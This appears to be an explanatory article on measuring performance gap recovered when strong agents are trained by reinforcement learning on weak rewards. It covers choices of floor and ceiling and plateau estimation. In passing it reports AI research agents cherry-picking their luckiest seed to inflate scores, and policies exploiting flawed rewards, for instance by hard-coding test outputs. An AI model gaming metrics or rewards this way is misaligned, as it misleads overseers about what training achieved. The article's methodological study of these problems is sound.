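# Measuring how much performance weak supervision recovers in agents trained by reinforcement learning

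## What does performance gap recovered measure, and what changes when the model is an agent?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a strong AI model performs after training on supervision from a weaker source. It is a ratio that equals 0 if the strong model did no better than a weak baseline and 1 if it did as well as the same model trained on correct supervision. PGR is used in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer reliably check. Researchers devised it for classifiers, models that assign each input to a category and whose performance is the percentage of inputs they categorize correctly.

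Developers now also train models as agents, which act over many steps in an environment such as a website or a code repository. They often use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a numerical reward makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Researchers can apply the same formula to an agent's scores, but the result is harder to interpret because the formula relies on several features of classification that agent training lacks.

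### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the measure at OpenAI; the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They started from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way of making a pretrained language model behave as its developers want. The method works when the people who rate the model's outputs can tell good ones from bad ones. It is unclear what happens when they cannot, say because the output is a million lines of intricate code. Nobody had a superhuman model to test this on, so Burns and colleagues built an analogy, with a small model in the place of the human rater:

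1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled a fresh set of examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those flawed labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The accuracies of the three models on a common test set go into one formula:

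PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap is 20 points, the student recovers 12 of them, and PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would score 60% and have a PGR of 0. PGR can also be negative or greater than 1. A student that scores 56% has a PGR of −0.2, and one that scores 84% has a PGR of 1.2.

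Burns and colleagues argue that a student can beat the model that labelled its training data because a strong pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, so the weak labels only have to indicate the right one. Training or prompting that brings out a skill the model already has is usually called elicitation.

The original results came from base models of the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Adding a "confidence loss" raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. This loss trains the student on a mix of the weak label and its own prediction rounded to yes or no, which lowers the penalty for confidently contradicting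 the supervisor. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

Results were worst in reward modelling, the setting closest to reinforcement learning, where plain fine-tuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses its output as the reward.

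Two less famous results from the same paper matter for agents. First, students often improved and then got worse as they fitted the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before they had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best point gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but they could identify that point only by using the correct labels. Second, in chess, some students with much weaker supervisors ended up performing worse than the same large model without fine-tuning. PGR can therefore be positive even when training made the model worse, because the formula compares the student with its supervisor and doesn't include the student's performance before training.

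Burns and colleagues took the accuracy of the reward model as the goal of their experiment, and did not use it to train an agent or any other model by reinforcement learning. "We do not study the RL step", they wrote. Their list of future work includes testing whether a reward model with a high PGR holds up when reinforcement learning optimises against it. Accuracy on a fixed test set cannot settle that, because a model under training keeps producing new outputs and drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates.

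### Where the measure has gone since

Most later work has stayed with classification. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents develop better weak-to-strong training methods, which were scored by PGR. Although agents did the research, the models they trained were classifiers. All three test problems required a binary judgement, such as which of two chat answers is better or whether a piece of code is correct. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences, while the AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, when the team applied the best method to mathematics and coding, it scored 0.94 and 0.47 respectively.

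A ratio near 1 on one pair of models and one dataset does not establish a general solution. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They also found that the agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. In an extreme case, the agents used that run to train the next generation of models.

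Even with a classifier, PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is very small. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak preference labels and reported PGRs as extreme as 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. In the negative case, the student's accuracy was 3.42 percentage points below its supervisor's, and the published numbers imply a gap of only about 0.26 points between the supervisor and the ceiling. For the positive figure, the implied gap is about 0.08 points. When the gap is this small, small chance differences in test accuracy can determine the ratio. Le and colleagues print the raw gain in points next to the ratio, a practice worth copying. They too leave training policies by reinforcement learning to future work.

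### A shopping agent

*WebShop* offers a simple example for learning the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built this simulated online shop, with 1.18 million real products, to train and test agents. The agent receives an instruction, such as to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. It can type a query on the search page. On every other page, it can click a button to open a product, pick a colour or go back. Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt.

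OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, gives the standard definitions. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. For a present-day shopping agent the policy is usually a language model that reads the page and writes out a click or a query. One complete attempt, from instruction to purchase, is an episode (also "trajectory" or "rollout"). The reward is the number the environment gives back after an action, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Policies usually involve chance, so the same policy can buy different shoes on different tries, and what training tries to raise is the expected return:

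J(π) = the average of R(τ) over episodes τ that the policy π produces

where R(τ) is the return of one episode. J(π) is the policy's score, the quantity that takes the place of accuracy.

WebShop pays out one reward, at the end, so the return is just that reward. It runs from 0 to 1:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is low enough) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

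The sneaker instruction has four requirements: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys waterproof black-and-blue sneakers for 70 dollars, but with hard soles, earns 3/4 = 0.75. The agent cannot see the attribute list used for scoring.

Training consists of many such episodes. The algorithm makes the actions that led to high returns more likely, and the updated policy produces the next batch of episodes. Chance affects which instructions come up and which actions the policy samples. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different policies, since a lucky purchase early on changes what the policy tries afterwards. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and the score can rise or fall between checkpoints.

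A weak-to-strong experiment in this shop could go as follows. The shop's own formula is the gold reward, the one that counts as correct. The experimenter hides it during training and substitutes a weak reward, perhaps the verdict of a small language model that reads the product page and guesses how well the purchase fits. The strong model before any reinforcement learning is the initial policy. Training on the weak reward turns it into the weak-trained policy, and a separate run on the gold reward gives the ceiling policy. Then, with every score in gold reward,

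PGR = (weak-trained score − floor) / (ceiling score − floor)

where the floor is the score that counts as zero recovery. The formula looks almost the same as before. Published experiments that fill it in for agents are few, and each of its terms is less secure than it was for a classifier.

### What a classifier experiment takes for granted

Accuracy always runs from 0 to 100%, and Burns and colleagues balanced their language datasets so that random guessing gives 50% on each. For an agent, the designer of the environment chooses the scale of the return. WebShop has two measures, the average reward and the success rate. The success rate counts only purchases with a perfect reward of 1, so the hard-soled sneakers earn a reward of 0.75 but don't count as a success.

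The choice of metric changes the ratio. The best agent that Yao and colleagues trained in 2022 averaged 62.4 out of 100 in reward and succeeded 28.7% of the time. A simple rule, which searches for the instruction text and buys the first result, got 45.6 and 9.6%, while human experts got 82.1 and 59.6%. None of this involved weak supervision, so the result is not a true PGR, but the same arithmetic applies. With the rule at zero and the experts at one, the same agent closes 46% of the gap in average reward and 38% in success rate.

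Measuring the ceiling for a classifier also takes little compute, since it needs only correct labels and a short fine-tuning run. Wen and colleagues needed less than two hours per run with their small models, and one representative run by Le and colleagues took under four minutes. An experimenter can repeat runs this short with several seeds to see whether the ceiling moves. An agent's ceiling comes from a full reinforcement learning run, which takes far more compute and may miss good strategies because they never came up in early episodes. The measured ceiling is therefore the score that one training effort reached, and a better effort might have reached a higher one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong agents on episodes recorded from weak ones, and in one case on ScienceWorld, a text environment of simple science tasks, an agent trained this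 way beat the supposed ceiling.

The supervisor's role also changes when the model is an agent. In the original experiment, the small model performs the same task as the large one, so its accuracy is the obvious floor, the score at which performance gap recovered is zero. A model that supplies a weak reward instead grades purchases, and may never have made one. One can measure how often its grades agree with the gold reward, but that percentage is not a return, so it can't be used in the formula. The evaluator has to choose another floor, such as the return of the initial policy or of a small trained agent. *Failure Trajectories* avoids this problem because its weak model acts in the environment and has a score there. But it studies learning from another agent's recorded attempts, which leaves open what happens when the weak model only supplies rewards.

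The last assumption concerns the student, and I think it is the one that matters most for interpretation.

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling intuitively as the strong model applying its full capabilities to the task, and they expect weak labels to elicit those capabilities without teaching new ones. This is plausible for their language tasks. With the largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks they checked, so those models already had most of the skill. An agent may also have to learn new skills during reinforcement learning. For example, general pretraining won't teach a policy how a particular shop's search engine ranks its results, but a few thousand episodes might. Both the weak-trained score and the ceiling score can then reflect a mix of old and new skill in unknown proportions, and PGR does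 not separate the two.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards and proxy rewards that need no correct answers, across several model families and three reasoning domains. It found that whether training generalised depended largely on the models' pretraining and on how far their written reasoning already supported their answers. Where training failed to generalise, fine-tuning on explicit reasoning traces before reinforcement learning restored the gains. The paper studied reasoning problems rather than long tasks in an environment like WebShop, so the finding may not fully transfer to agents. If it does, the same weak reward could produce a high PGR with one initial policy and a low PGR with another, and PGR would reflect the combination of model and reward more than the quality of the supervision.

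## Which score should count as zero recovery?

For an agent, every score in the PGR formula is an expected return J, measured in gold reward. With F for the floor, the formula is

PGR = (J(weak-trained policy) − F) / (J(ceiling policy) − F)

The J terms come from the two trained policies, so only F remains to be chosen. Burns and colleagues were able to use their weak supervisor's own score as F. But an agent's supervisor may do quite a different job from the agent, in which case several scores could reasonably serve as the zero point.

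The choice can change the result a great deal, which is easier to see after some rearranging:

PGR = 1 − (J(ceiling policy) − J(weak-trained policy)) / (J(ceiling policy) − F)

The numerator is the shortfall, which is the return lost by training on the weak reward instead of the gold one. Only the denominator depends on the floor. As long as the weak-trained policy scores below the ceiling, a lower floor increases the denominator, which shrinks the fraction and raises PGR. An experimenter can therefore report a high PGR by picking a low floor, without improving the supervision.

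### A judge has an accuracy but no return

A weak model can supervise an agent by attempting the tasks itself and recording the episodes as demonstrations for the strong model to imitate. It can also grade single steps, for example by judging whether a click in WebShop brought the agent closer to a suitable product, or give one reward at the end for the agent's purchase.

A weak model that supplies demonstrations has its own score on the task, which can serve as the floor, as it did for classifiers. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned larger language models on solutions to mathematics problems written by small ones. Its "reasoning gap recovered" is the same measure as PGR. The floor is the small model's score, and the ceiling is the score of the same large model after reinforcement learning on correct answers.

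A model that grades steps or purchases has an accuracy but no return, and using its accuracy as the floor in the PGR formula gives a meaningless result. Suppose the model grades 80% of purchases correctly, the weak-trained policy has a return of 0.58, and the ceiling policy has a return of 0.70. PGR would then be (0.58 − 0.80) / (0.70 − 0.80) = 2.2, which would appear to be more than twice a full recovery.

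A judge's accuracy also only loosely predicts the return of the policy it trains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten reward models, each trained on data with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as flawed proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. The same chat model was then optimised against each proxy to measure how much of the possible gain in gold reward it achieved. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and that share of the gain was 0.61, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. It was 0.75 with best-of-n sampling, a gentler method that draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Policies trained on about equally accurate proxies could end up with quite different scores.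 The task was to answer single chat prompts. An agent that acts over many steps has more chances to reach situations that its judge scores wrongly, so accuracy may predict its return even less well.

The evaluator can let the judge act in the environment and record its return. This gives a valid floor, but it measures a skill that the judge did not use as a supervisor. A small model may recognise a waterproof shoe from its product page but be bad at finding one. Some weak rewards don't come from a model. An incomplete set of software tests can grade a coding agent's work but can't write code, so it has no return to use as a floor.

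### Four floors

In an environment with gold returns between 0 and 1, the weak-trained policy might score 0.58 and the ceiling policy 0.70, a shortfall of 0.12.

An agent that picks its actions at random scores 0.05. With this score as the floor, PGR measures how much of the ceiling policy's advantage over chance the weak-trained policy has, whether it comes from pretraining, earlier fine-tuning or the weak reward. For a language-model agent, the evaluator has to define "random", because an agent that clicks random buttons in WebShop will occasionally buy something passable, while one that types random characters will rarely complete a valid action.

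The weak model scores 0.30 when it acts as the agent. Using this score as zero recovery is closest to the original definition, and PGR then measures how far the student outperforms its supervisor. The score depends on how the experimenter prepared the weak model. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their supervisors on correct labels. The equivalent for agents would be a small model trained on the gold reward, which can score far higher than the same model straight from pretraining.

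The initial policy scores 0.42. With this floor, PGR is the share of the improvement available from gold training that weak training delivered.

Finally, the experimenter can train the strong model on a reward that carries no information about what it did. One way is to shuffle the weak rewards among the episodes of each batch, which keeps the mix of high and low rewards but attaches them to the wrong episodes. On average, such a reward favours no action over any other, but the score can still move because real training algorithms clip and rescale their updates. Suppose this run ends at 0.46. PGR with this floor compares the gain from the content of the weak reward with the gain from the content of the gold reward.

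The table shows recovery for the same weak-trained policy under all four floors. It also shows recovery when that policy's score is replaced with the untrained initial policy's score or with 0.36, a worse training outcome.

| Floor | Its return | PGR at 0.58 (weak-trained policy) | PGR at 0.42 (initial policy, untrained) | PGR at 0.36 (a worse outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
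| Weak model as agent | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Initial policy | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| Uninformative reward | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.42 |

The same training run can be reported as recovering 82% of the gap or 50% of it, depending on which score counts as zero. With the weak agent as the floor, the initial policy already has a PGR of (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.30 before training. If a paper reports a PGR of 0.70 on this scale, training raised the PGR by only 0.40, from 0.30 to 0.70.

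Readers can convert between floors if they know where the new floor falls on the old scale. If b is the PGR that the new floor would have under the old one, then

new PGR = (old PGR − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is 0.30, and (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57, as in the table. The conversion requires only one extra number, the untrained model's score, which papers don't always report.

### What a negative value means

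In each case below, the ceiling policy scores higher than the floor.

With random actions as the floor, PGR is negative only when the trained policy does worse than chance, which makes a negative PGR a very poor warning of harmful training. Returns in the example cannot fall below 0, so PGR cannot fall below −0.05/0.65 = −0.08. A weak reward that lowered the initial policy's return from 0.42 to 0.10 would still produce a positive PGR of 0.08.

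If the weak agent's score counts as zero recovery, a negative PGR means that the supervisor does the task better than its student. Training may have made the student worse, or the student may have started out behind the supervisor and not caught up. Training can also make the student worse when PGR is positive, as in the chess results of Burns and colleagues. In the last column of the table, training lowered the strong model's return from 0.42 to 0.36, yet PGR is 0.15.

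PGR has the same sign as the change in performance only if the initial policy's score counts as zero. A negative PGR then means that the developer would have done better to keep the model as it was before training.

A policy can improve during training and still have a negative PGR if zero is set at the score of a policy trained on an uninformative reward. For example, if the weak-trained policy had reached 0.44, its PGR would have been 0.07 relative to the initial policy but −0.08 relative to the policy trained on shuffled rewards. Training with the judge's rewards would have helped, but less than training with shuffled ones.

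### Published results that change with the floor

The same calculation works with the scores that Yuan and colleagues published for real models, even though these are reasoning models that write out one solution per problem and do not act in an environment.

One student was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, fine-tuned on the solutions of a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. On the MATH benchmark, the teacher solved 32.2% of the problems, the student 52.0% after this training, and the ceiling model 80.2%. With the teacher as the floor, the paper reports a recovery of 41.25%. But the student had solved 60.2% before the training, which would already count as a recovery of 58% on that scale. With the untrained student as the floor, PGR is (52.0 − 60.2) / (80.2 − 60.2) = −0.41. The sign also flips on the olympiad problems and on the AMC, a school mathematics competition. On a fourth mathematics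 benchmark, Minerva, PGR stays positive and hardly changes (0.60 against 0.54).

The paper's best-known figure depends less on the choice of floor. The student reached 79.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, after every solution with a wrong final answer was discarded. PGR is 0.94 with either floor because the teacher (59.0%) and the untrained student (60.2%) scored almost the same. However, the filter uses the correct answers, so this supervision was not purely weak.

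In other cases the weak-model floor makes a good result look poor. A 14-billion-parameter student learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had already been trained by reinforcement learning. On olympiad problems, the teacher scored 41.8%, while the student scored 25.8% before training and 42.1% after it. The ceiling was 44.7%. The reported recovery is 9.8% because the student barely passed its teacher. Measured from the untrained student's score, recovery is 86%.

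A weak model's score is therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound on the initial policy's score. For judging supervision of an agent, the initial policy is the better default. It is available for any form of supervision, it requires one evaluation and no training, and the sign of the resulting recovery shows whether training improved or worsened the agent. However, the measured recovery then includes gains that almost any training might bring, such as writing actions in the format the environment accepts or finishing before the step limit. Using a run with an uninformative reward as the baseline can exclude some of these gains, but it requires another full reinforcement learning run, ideally with several seeds. The weak agent's score remains useful for comparisons with the classification literature. If a paper reports all the raw returns, readers can compute whichever ratio they need.

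### Older ratios of the same form

Reinforcement learning researchers were dividing one score difference by another long before PGR, mostly to compare results across games whose points have nothing in common. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe the version that DeepMind used for its deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score:

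human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play is at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. Random play was a natural floor for this kind of agent because its network started with random weights, so the initial policy had almost no skill and scored about the same as random play. The two scores differ when training starts from a pretrained language model, as with the 0.05 and 0.42 in the example.

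Very small gaps between the reference scores distort these ratios, just as they do for classifiers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) tested DQN on the basketball game Double Dunk under two conditions. With the standard start, random play scored −18.6 and the human −15.5, so DQN's score of −18.07 was 17% of the way from random to human. When episodes began at points taken from a human expert's game, random play scored −16.0 and the human −14.4, so DQN's score of −21.6 became −350%. DQN was worse than random play in the second test, but the percentage is so extreme largely because the gap was only 1.6 points.

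In the Video Pinball test with human starting points, random play scored 20,452 and the human only 15,641, so the score that counts as 100% was lower than the score that counts as 0%. By the formula as printed, the improved agent's score of 148,884, more than nine times the human's, would be about −2,670%. The table in the paper lists it as +2,670%, which fits only if van Hasselt and colleagues divided by the absolute value of the gap between the human and random scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) includes that absolute value in its formula. A positive result then always means the agent beat random play, but an agent that exactly matched the human in Video Pinball would get −100% instead of 100%. An absolute value doesn't fix PGR either. If the ceiling policy scores no higher than the floor, there is no gap to recover, and the evaluator should report the returns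 and leave out the ratio.

The same form appears in *D4RL*, a benchmark for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, define

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

where the random score is the average return over 100 episodes of uniformly random actions. That recipe is the same everywhere, but the expert changes from one group of tasks to the next. It is a hand-written controller for the simple mazes and the traffic tasks, an estimate of the maximum possible score for a driving simulator and a robot kitchen, and a trained reinforcement learning agent for the standard walking robots. A score of 50 is halfway to an existing program in the first case and halfway to perfection in the second. An average of PGRs over several environments has the same weakness, and it gets worse if the floor changes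 as well.

The closest relative of PGR comes from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Its "normalised drop ratio" is

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where π₀ is the initial policy, π is that policy after training on the proxy reward, and π* is the same policy after training on the gold reward. This is PGR with the initial policy as the floor. The name is misleading, because the ratio is 1 when nothing has dropped and falls as the loss grows. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained π and π* with exactly the same hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and number of steps that the experimenter fixes in advance. Without this precaution, the shortfall could reflect a shorter or clumsier training run as well as a worse reward.

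They arrived at this ratio as a practical stand-in for another quantity, regret:

regret = (best − J(π)) / (best − worst)

Here "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest gold rewards of any policy within a fixed statistical distance of the initial one. One minus the regret is again a PGR, with the worst reachable policy as the floor, and it always lies between 0 and 1 for a policy within that distance. Nobody can search all those policies, so the paper uses the gold-trained policy in place of the best one and the initial policy in place of the worst. This substitution also has an advantage, because a reward that makes the model worse now gives a negative score instead of the small positive one the original measure would have given.

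### What random play revealed in ProcGen

The random floor is too low to be the main zero point for a pretrained agent, but a recent result from video games illustrates the risk of leaving it out. ProcGen is a set of games that generate new levels automatically. Researchers train an agent on some levels, test it on others and report the difference in score as its generalisation gap. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) also measures the return of uniformly random actions on the same levels with the same evaluation code, a reference that such reports almost always omit. The study covers eight games, with six PPO runs per game and fairly short training, and involves no weak supervision.

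In a game called heist, which pays 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, the trained agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, while random play averaged 3.15. The agents completed about 29% of the levels and random play about 32%, a difference well within the noise. With longer training and more parallel games, the return on the training levels rose to 6.94, but the return on new levels was only 3.00. In five of the eight games, the agents were clearly better than random play on new levels.

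Comparing scores with the floor also exposed a problem with how agents choose actions at test time. A policy assigns a probability to each action, and the evaluator can either draw an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game miner, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 by drawing actions and 0.60 by taking the most probable one, while random play scored 1.17. With the game's published maximum of 13 as the ceiling, the ratio is 0.40 for drawing actions and −0.05 for taking the most probable one. Keshari suggests, without having isolated the cause, that an undecided policy may get stuck repeating a failing move that random play would eventually abandon. In the game fruitbot, however, taking the most probable action gave the higher return.

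For language-model agents, the same choice comes from the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one. The floor, the weak-trained policy and the ceiling policy therefore need the same temperature, tools, step limit and tasks. Measuring a new floor can be quick (Keshari measured random play in minutes), and a floor copied from another paper may match none of these settings.

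Keshari also says that beating random play proves little. The original ProcGen benchmark set its zero higher, at the score of a policy trained with the screen masked out. This policy trains in full and can learn which actions earn reward on average, but it cannot respond to what is happening in the game. It resembles the uninformative-reward floor, except that the information is removed from the input instead of the reward. In coinrun, the trained agents' return of 5.72 gives a ratio of 0.36 if random play counts as zero, but only 0.14 if the masked policy does. Random play itself scores −0.34 on the masked-policy scale. In dodgeball, the agents did significantly better than random play but scored −0.02 on the masked-policy scale.

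## How is the ceiling policy built, and when is it not a ceiling?

An agent's measured ceiling is the score that one training run happened to reach. If a longer or better run would have scored higher, the reported PGR is too high.

Suppose the floor is 0.30 and the weak-trained policy scores 0.50. An experimenter who stops the gold run early, at 0.55, reports a PGR of 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. If the same run would have levelled off at 0.70, PGR is really 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, although the weak supervision is exactly the same. In general,

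corrected PGR = reported PGR × (reported ceiling − floor) / (better ceiling − floor)

### Building the ceiling

1. Choose a gold reward and keep it out of the weak supervision. The weak supervisor can learn from gold verdicts, as it did in the original experiment, provided that it then grades different tasks. Some leaks are easy to miss. The researchers behind *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* kept only problems that a model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. They used the correct answers to find these problems, then drew on the same pool for the runs with noisy rewards. Comparisons between the runs remain fair, but a developer who had only a weak reward could not have selected the problems this way.

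2. Start both runs from the same initial policy. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) shows how much the start can matter. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. GRPO alone reached an accuracy of 35.00%. It reached 69.30% when the model was first fine-tuned on just eight examples, which had corrupted reasoning and showed only the form of an answer. If only the weak-trained policy had such a warm-up, PGR would credit the weak reward with the gain.

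3. Match the algorithm, the tasks and the training budget. A weak judge that is itself a language model uses compute for every verdict, so with equal GPU-hours the weak-trained policy may get fewer episodes than the ceiling policy. It is cleaner to match the number of episodes and report the compute separately.

4. Tune settings such as the learning rate by a rule fixed in advance.

5. Train the ceiling policy until its score stops rising on tasks outside the training set. The training reward can level off because the model has memorised its tasks. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on eight mathematics problems came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps. By then it had gained 10.8 points on a separate test, MATH-500. A Qwen model half its size, with extra pretraining on mathematics, took 302 steps and gained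 29.7 points. The Llama model's training reward also rose along nearly the same curve when most of the labels were wrong.

6. Compare the final policies on a further set of held-out tasks, which played no part in tuning or in deciding when to stop.

7. Check that the ceiling policy has not exploited the gold reward. A coding agent, for example, can pass a test by hard-coding the expected output. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, found that rising rewards often failed to reflect better reasoning and sometimes coincided with worse performance. The experimenter can apply a stricter check to every policy and read a sample of episodes. If the stricter check lowers the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.60 and leaves the other scores in the example unchanged, PGR rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

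### One recipe for both runs, or the best recipe for each

Wen, Lou and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both runs. The drawback is that one set of hyperparameters may suit one reward better than the other. For example, most training recipes can include a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy. A flawed reward often needs a heavier penalty, because a policy that drifts further has more chances to find the flaws.

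The scores below are invented to show the effect, with a floor of 0.30.

| Setting | Weak-trained score | Ceiling score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light penalty for both | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Heavy penalty for both | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Best penalty for each | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Tuning the recipe on the gold run and copying it to the weak run gives 0.40. Tuning it on the weak run and copying it to the gold run gives 0.67, mostly because the heavy penalty lowers the ceiling.

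Tuning each run separately avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which weak-trained policy is best. The experimenter can use gold scores to choose the ceiling policy, since the ceiling is meant to show what correct supervision can achieve. A developer with only weak supervision would have no gold scores and would probably choose the policy with the highest weak reward. That may well be the one trained with the light penalty, which had more freedom to exploit the judge's mistakes. In that case, the result to report is a gold score of 0.46, for a PGR of 0.40. Choosing the heavy-penalty policy for its better gold score raises PGR to 0.50, but the extra 0.10 comes from using gold scores to make the choice.

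Burns and colleagues measured a leak of this kind. On their language tasks, choosing the stopping point with correct labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than choosing it with weak labels. In reward modelling, it added about 5 points compared with training to the end. They called this cheating and ruled it out as a method. They checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, but they held out their largest model (GPT-4) and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. An agent study could hold out whole environments in the same way.

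Gold information can also enter through the training data. Yuan and colleagues, for example, discarded solutions with wrong final answers. Without this filter, the student of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher recovered 58% of the gap on MATH instead of 94%.

Matched settings show how much performance is lost when only the reward changes, while separate tuning shows how close a developer with only weak supervision could come to the best known result. If a study can run only matched settings, it should at least report which reward the recipe was tuned for.

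### Estimating a plateau that the run has not reached

Training an agent until its score stops rising can be too expensive. The alternative is to fit a curve to the part of the run that exists and read off where it levels out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed such a method in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems. Their curve is

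R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the training compute, R(C) the score at that point, R₀ the starting score and A the plateau. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose that, in the example with a floor of 0.30, the initial policy also scores 0.30, and that A = 0.70, B = 2 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. The gold run then reaches 0.55 after about 1,300 GPU-hours and 0.68 after about 4,400. An experimenter would need more than three times as much compute to find that PGR is about 0.53 rather than 0.80.

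Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems and measured the model's average score on them every 100 training steps, with 16 answers per problem. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because scores rise in a different pattern during that period. They then tried values of A from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

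In the largest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model had a plateau of 0.645. Training continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the new scores closely followed the prediction. According to the fitted values, the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain at the halfway point and 98% by the end.

The suggested error margin on the plateau is 0.02, based on three independent runs of a smaller experiment. In the example, where the estimated ceiling is 0.70, that margin puts PGR between 0.48 and 0.53. The choice of curve can change the estimate far more. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a plateau of 1.0 when fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours changed that prediction to 0.74, while the plateau of the saturating curve stayed at 0.645.

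Even a well-estimated plateau is specific to one recipe. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted plateau from 0.52 to 0.61. With a floor of 0.30 and a weak-trained score of 0.50, this change would lower PGR from 0.91 to 0.65. Some recipes that were ahead early in training had lower plateaus. A run can also stop improving because it has become unstable. In these experiments, instability often followed when more than 10–15% of answers hit the length limit and were cut off.

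Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give a reason for more caution. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs: the saturating curve and a simpler one in which the score rises by the same amount every time compute doubles. Both fitted almost equally well, although the simpler curve has no plateau. They extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve without a plateau, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues add that the plateau usually appears too late for most training budgets to reach.

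Both papers studied models that answer a single prompt, and Khatri and colleagues leave agents to future work. For now, it is best to report an agent's fitted plateau as a second estimate next to the measured one, for example "0.80 at 1,300 GPU-hours and 0.50 at the estimated plateau". The method suits only the ceiling run, because its curve can never fall and the gold score of a policy trained on a weak reward may well fall.

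### Why a weak reward can beat the gold reward for a time

The correct reward may not train the best policy, because a reward also has to distinguish the model's better current attempts from its worse ones, and a correct reward can do this poorly.

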